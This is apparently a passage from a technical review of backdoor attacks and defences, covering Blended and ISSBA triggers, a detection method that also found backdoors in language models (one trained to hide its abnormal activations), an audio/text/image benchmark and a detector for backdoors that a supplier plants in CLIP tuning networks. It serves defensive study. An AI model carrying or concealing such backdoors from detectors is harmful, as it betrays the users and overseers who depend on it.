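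### Can a planted trigger stand in for a natural fault?

Keenan and colleagues hope that methods developed on backdoors will also find faults that nobody planted. They offer some evidence that their method is not limited to image triggers, but researchers had planted the behaviours in those tests too. The method detected backdoors in language models, including one trained to make its internal activations look normal. It also distinguished two characters in an arithmetic model, one who judged sums correctly and another who followed a wrong rule, even though both answered only "true" or "false".

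Adversarial images and images from outside the training data are closer to natural problems, because the network was not specially trained on them. The method detected adversarial images fairly well. It was competitive at detecting unfamiliar images one at a time, but did not beat the best existing detectors.

The argument for why the method works may also apply poorly to many natural faults, because it depends on the abnormal mechanism having little effect on clean images. A planted backdoor meets that condition because the attacker wants the network to pass ordinary tests. But if a network recognises cows partly by the grass around them, the weights that detect grass help it classify most clean photographs of cows. The trusted set would probably include cows on grass, and the network would use the same weights to classify them, so a wrong answer caused by grass could look normal to the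 method. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that the defender must trust how the network processed the reference images, as well as its answers.

Blended and ISSBA are also unusually clear-cut faults. In both, one feature predicts one label almost perfectly, the change happens at a known moment, and the researcher can make a clean and a triggered copy of the same photograph. A natural shortcut may be only slightly more common in one class than another, and nobody has a list of the images it affects. Blended is a useful first test because a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on natural shortcuts, but a method that succeeds on it may still fail on them.

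Some natural faults resemble planted triggers. Raj and colleagues, for example, found that certain accessories could make a network assign most faces to one class, even when it had no planted backdoor. Testing the method on networks like these would be closer to its intended use.

### Tests beyond image classifiers

Researchers have also adapted the two attacks to other kinds of data and model. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for images, text and audio, with 17 attacks, seven defences and eleven datasets. It includes ISSBA as an image attack and Blended only as an audio attack. It lists the Blended trigger as local, meaning that it affects part of the recording. The name "Blended" now covers this kind of audio trigger as well as image triggers such as a cartoon spread over a photograph.

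*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests Blended on CLIP, a model that turns a photograph and a set of class descriptions into lists of numbers, then picks the description most similar to the photograph. In the method it studies, a company adapts CLIP to a customer's classes by training only a small extra network, which adjusts the descriptions to suit each photograph. CLIP's large image and text networks stay unchanged. The attacker is the company, and the backdoor is in the small network, so detectors that look for damage in CLIP's image network miss it.

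Their detector takes each candidate class $c$ in turn and searches for one pattern δ that pushes unrelated photographs into it. If $l_k$ is the similarity score for class $k$, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne c} l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the classes. No colour value may change by more than 4 levels out of 255. A class is suspicious if the search succeeds quickly and the pattern works on most other photographs.

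Jindal and colleagues used Blended to poison 10% of the tuning images in each of ten datasets. Their detector found the target class in all ten models and wrongly flagged one other class. Neural Cleanse found two of the ten and wrongly flagged 24 classes. Pixel Backdoor, a newer search method, also found all ten but wrongly flagged eight others. Jindal and colleagues then tuned the models on correctly labeled photographs containing the recovered pattern, which cut Blended's average ASR from 99.7% to 7.6% with no loss of accuracy.

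The recovered pattern is probably a substitute for the trigger rather than a copy, because at the usual ratio of 0.2, Blended can change a colour value by up to 51 levels, far more than the search allows. The search's success fits the earlier finding by Abad, Franch and colleagues that faint computed patterns can activate a Blended backdoor.

Across all four attacks in the study, the detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. Only ten of the models were clean, so labelling every model "backdoored" would have been correct for 40 of them. The detector flagged one clean model as backdoored, but ten clean models are too few to estimate how often a customer would wrongly reject an honest supplier's work.

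Jindal and colleagues did not test ISSBA. A search for one shared pattern should have more difficulty with a trigger that varies between images, but Neural Cleanse's high scores on the benchmark version make this uncertain. A useful test would need newly encoded images and a swap test to confirm that their triggers do not transfer between images.
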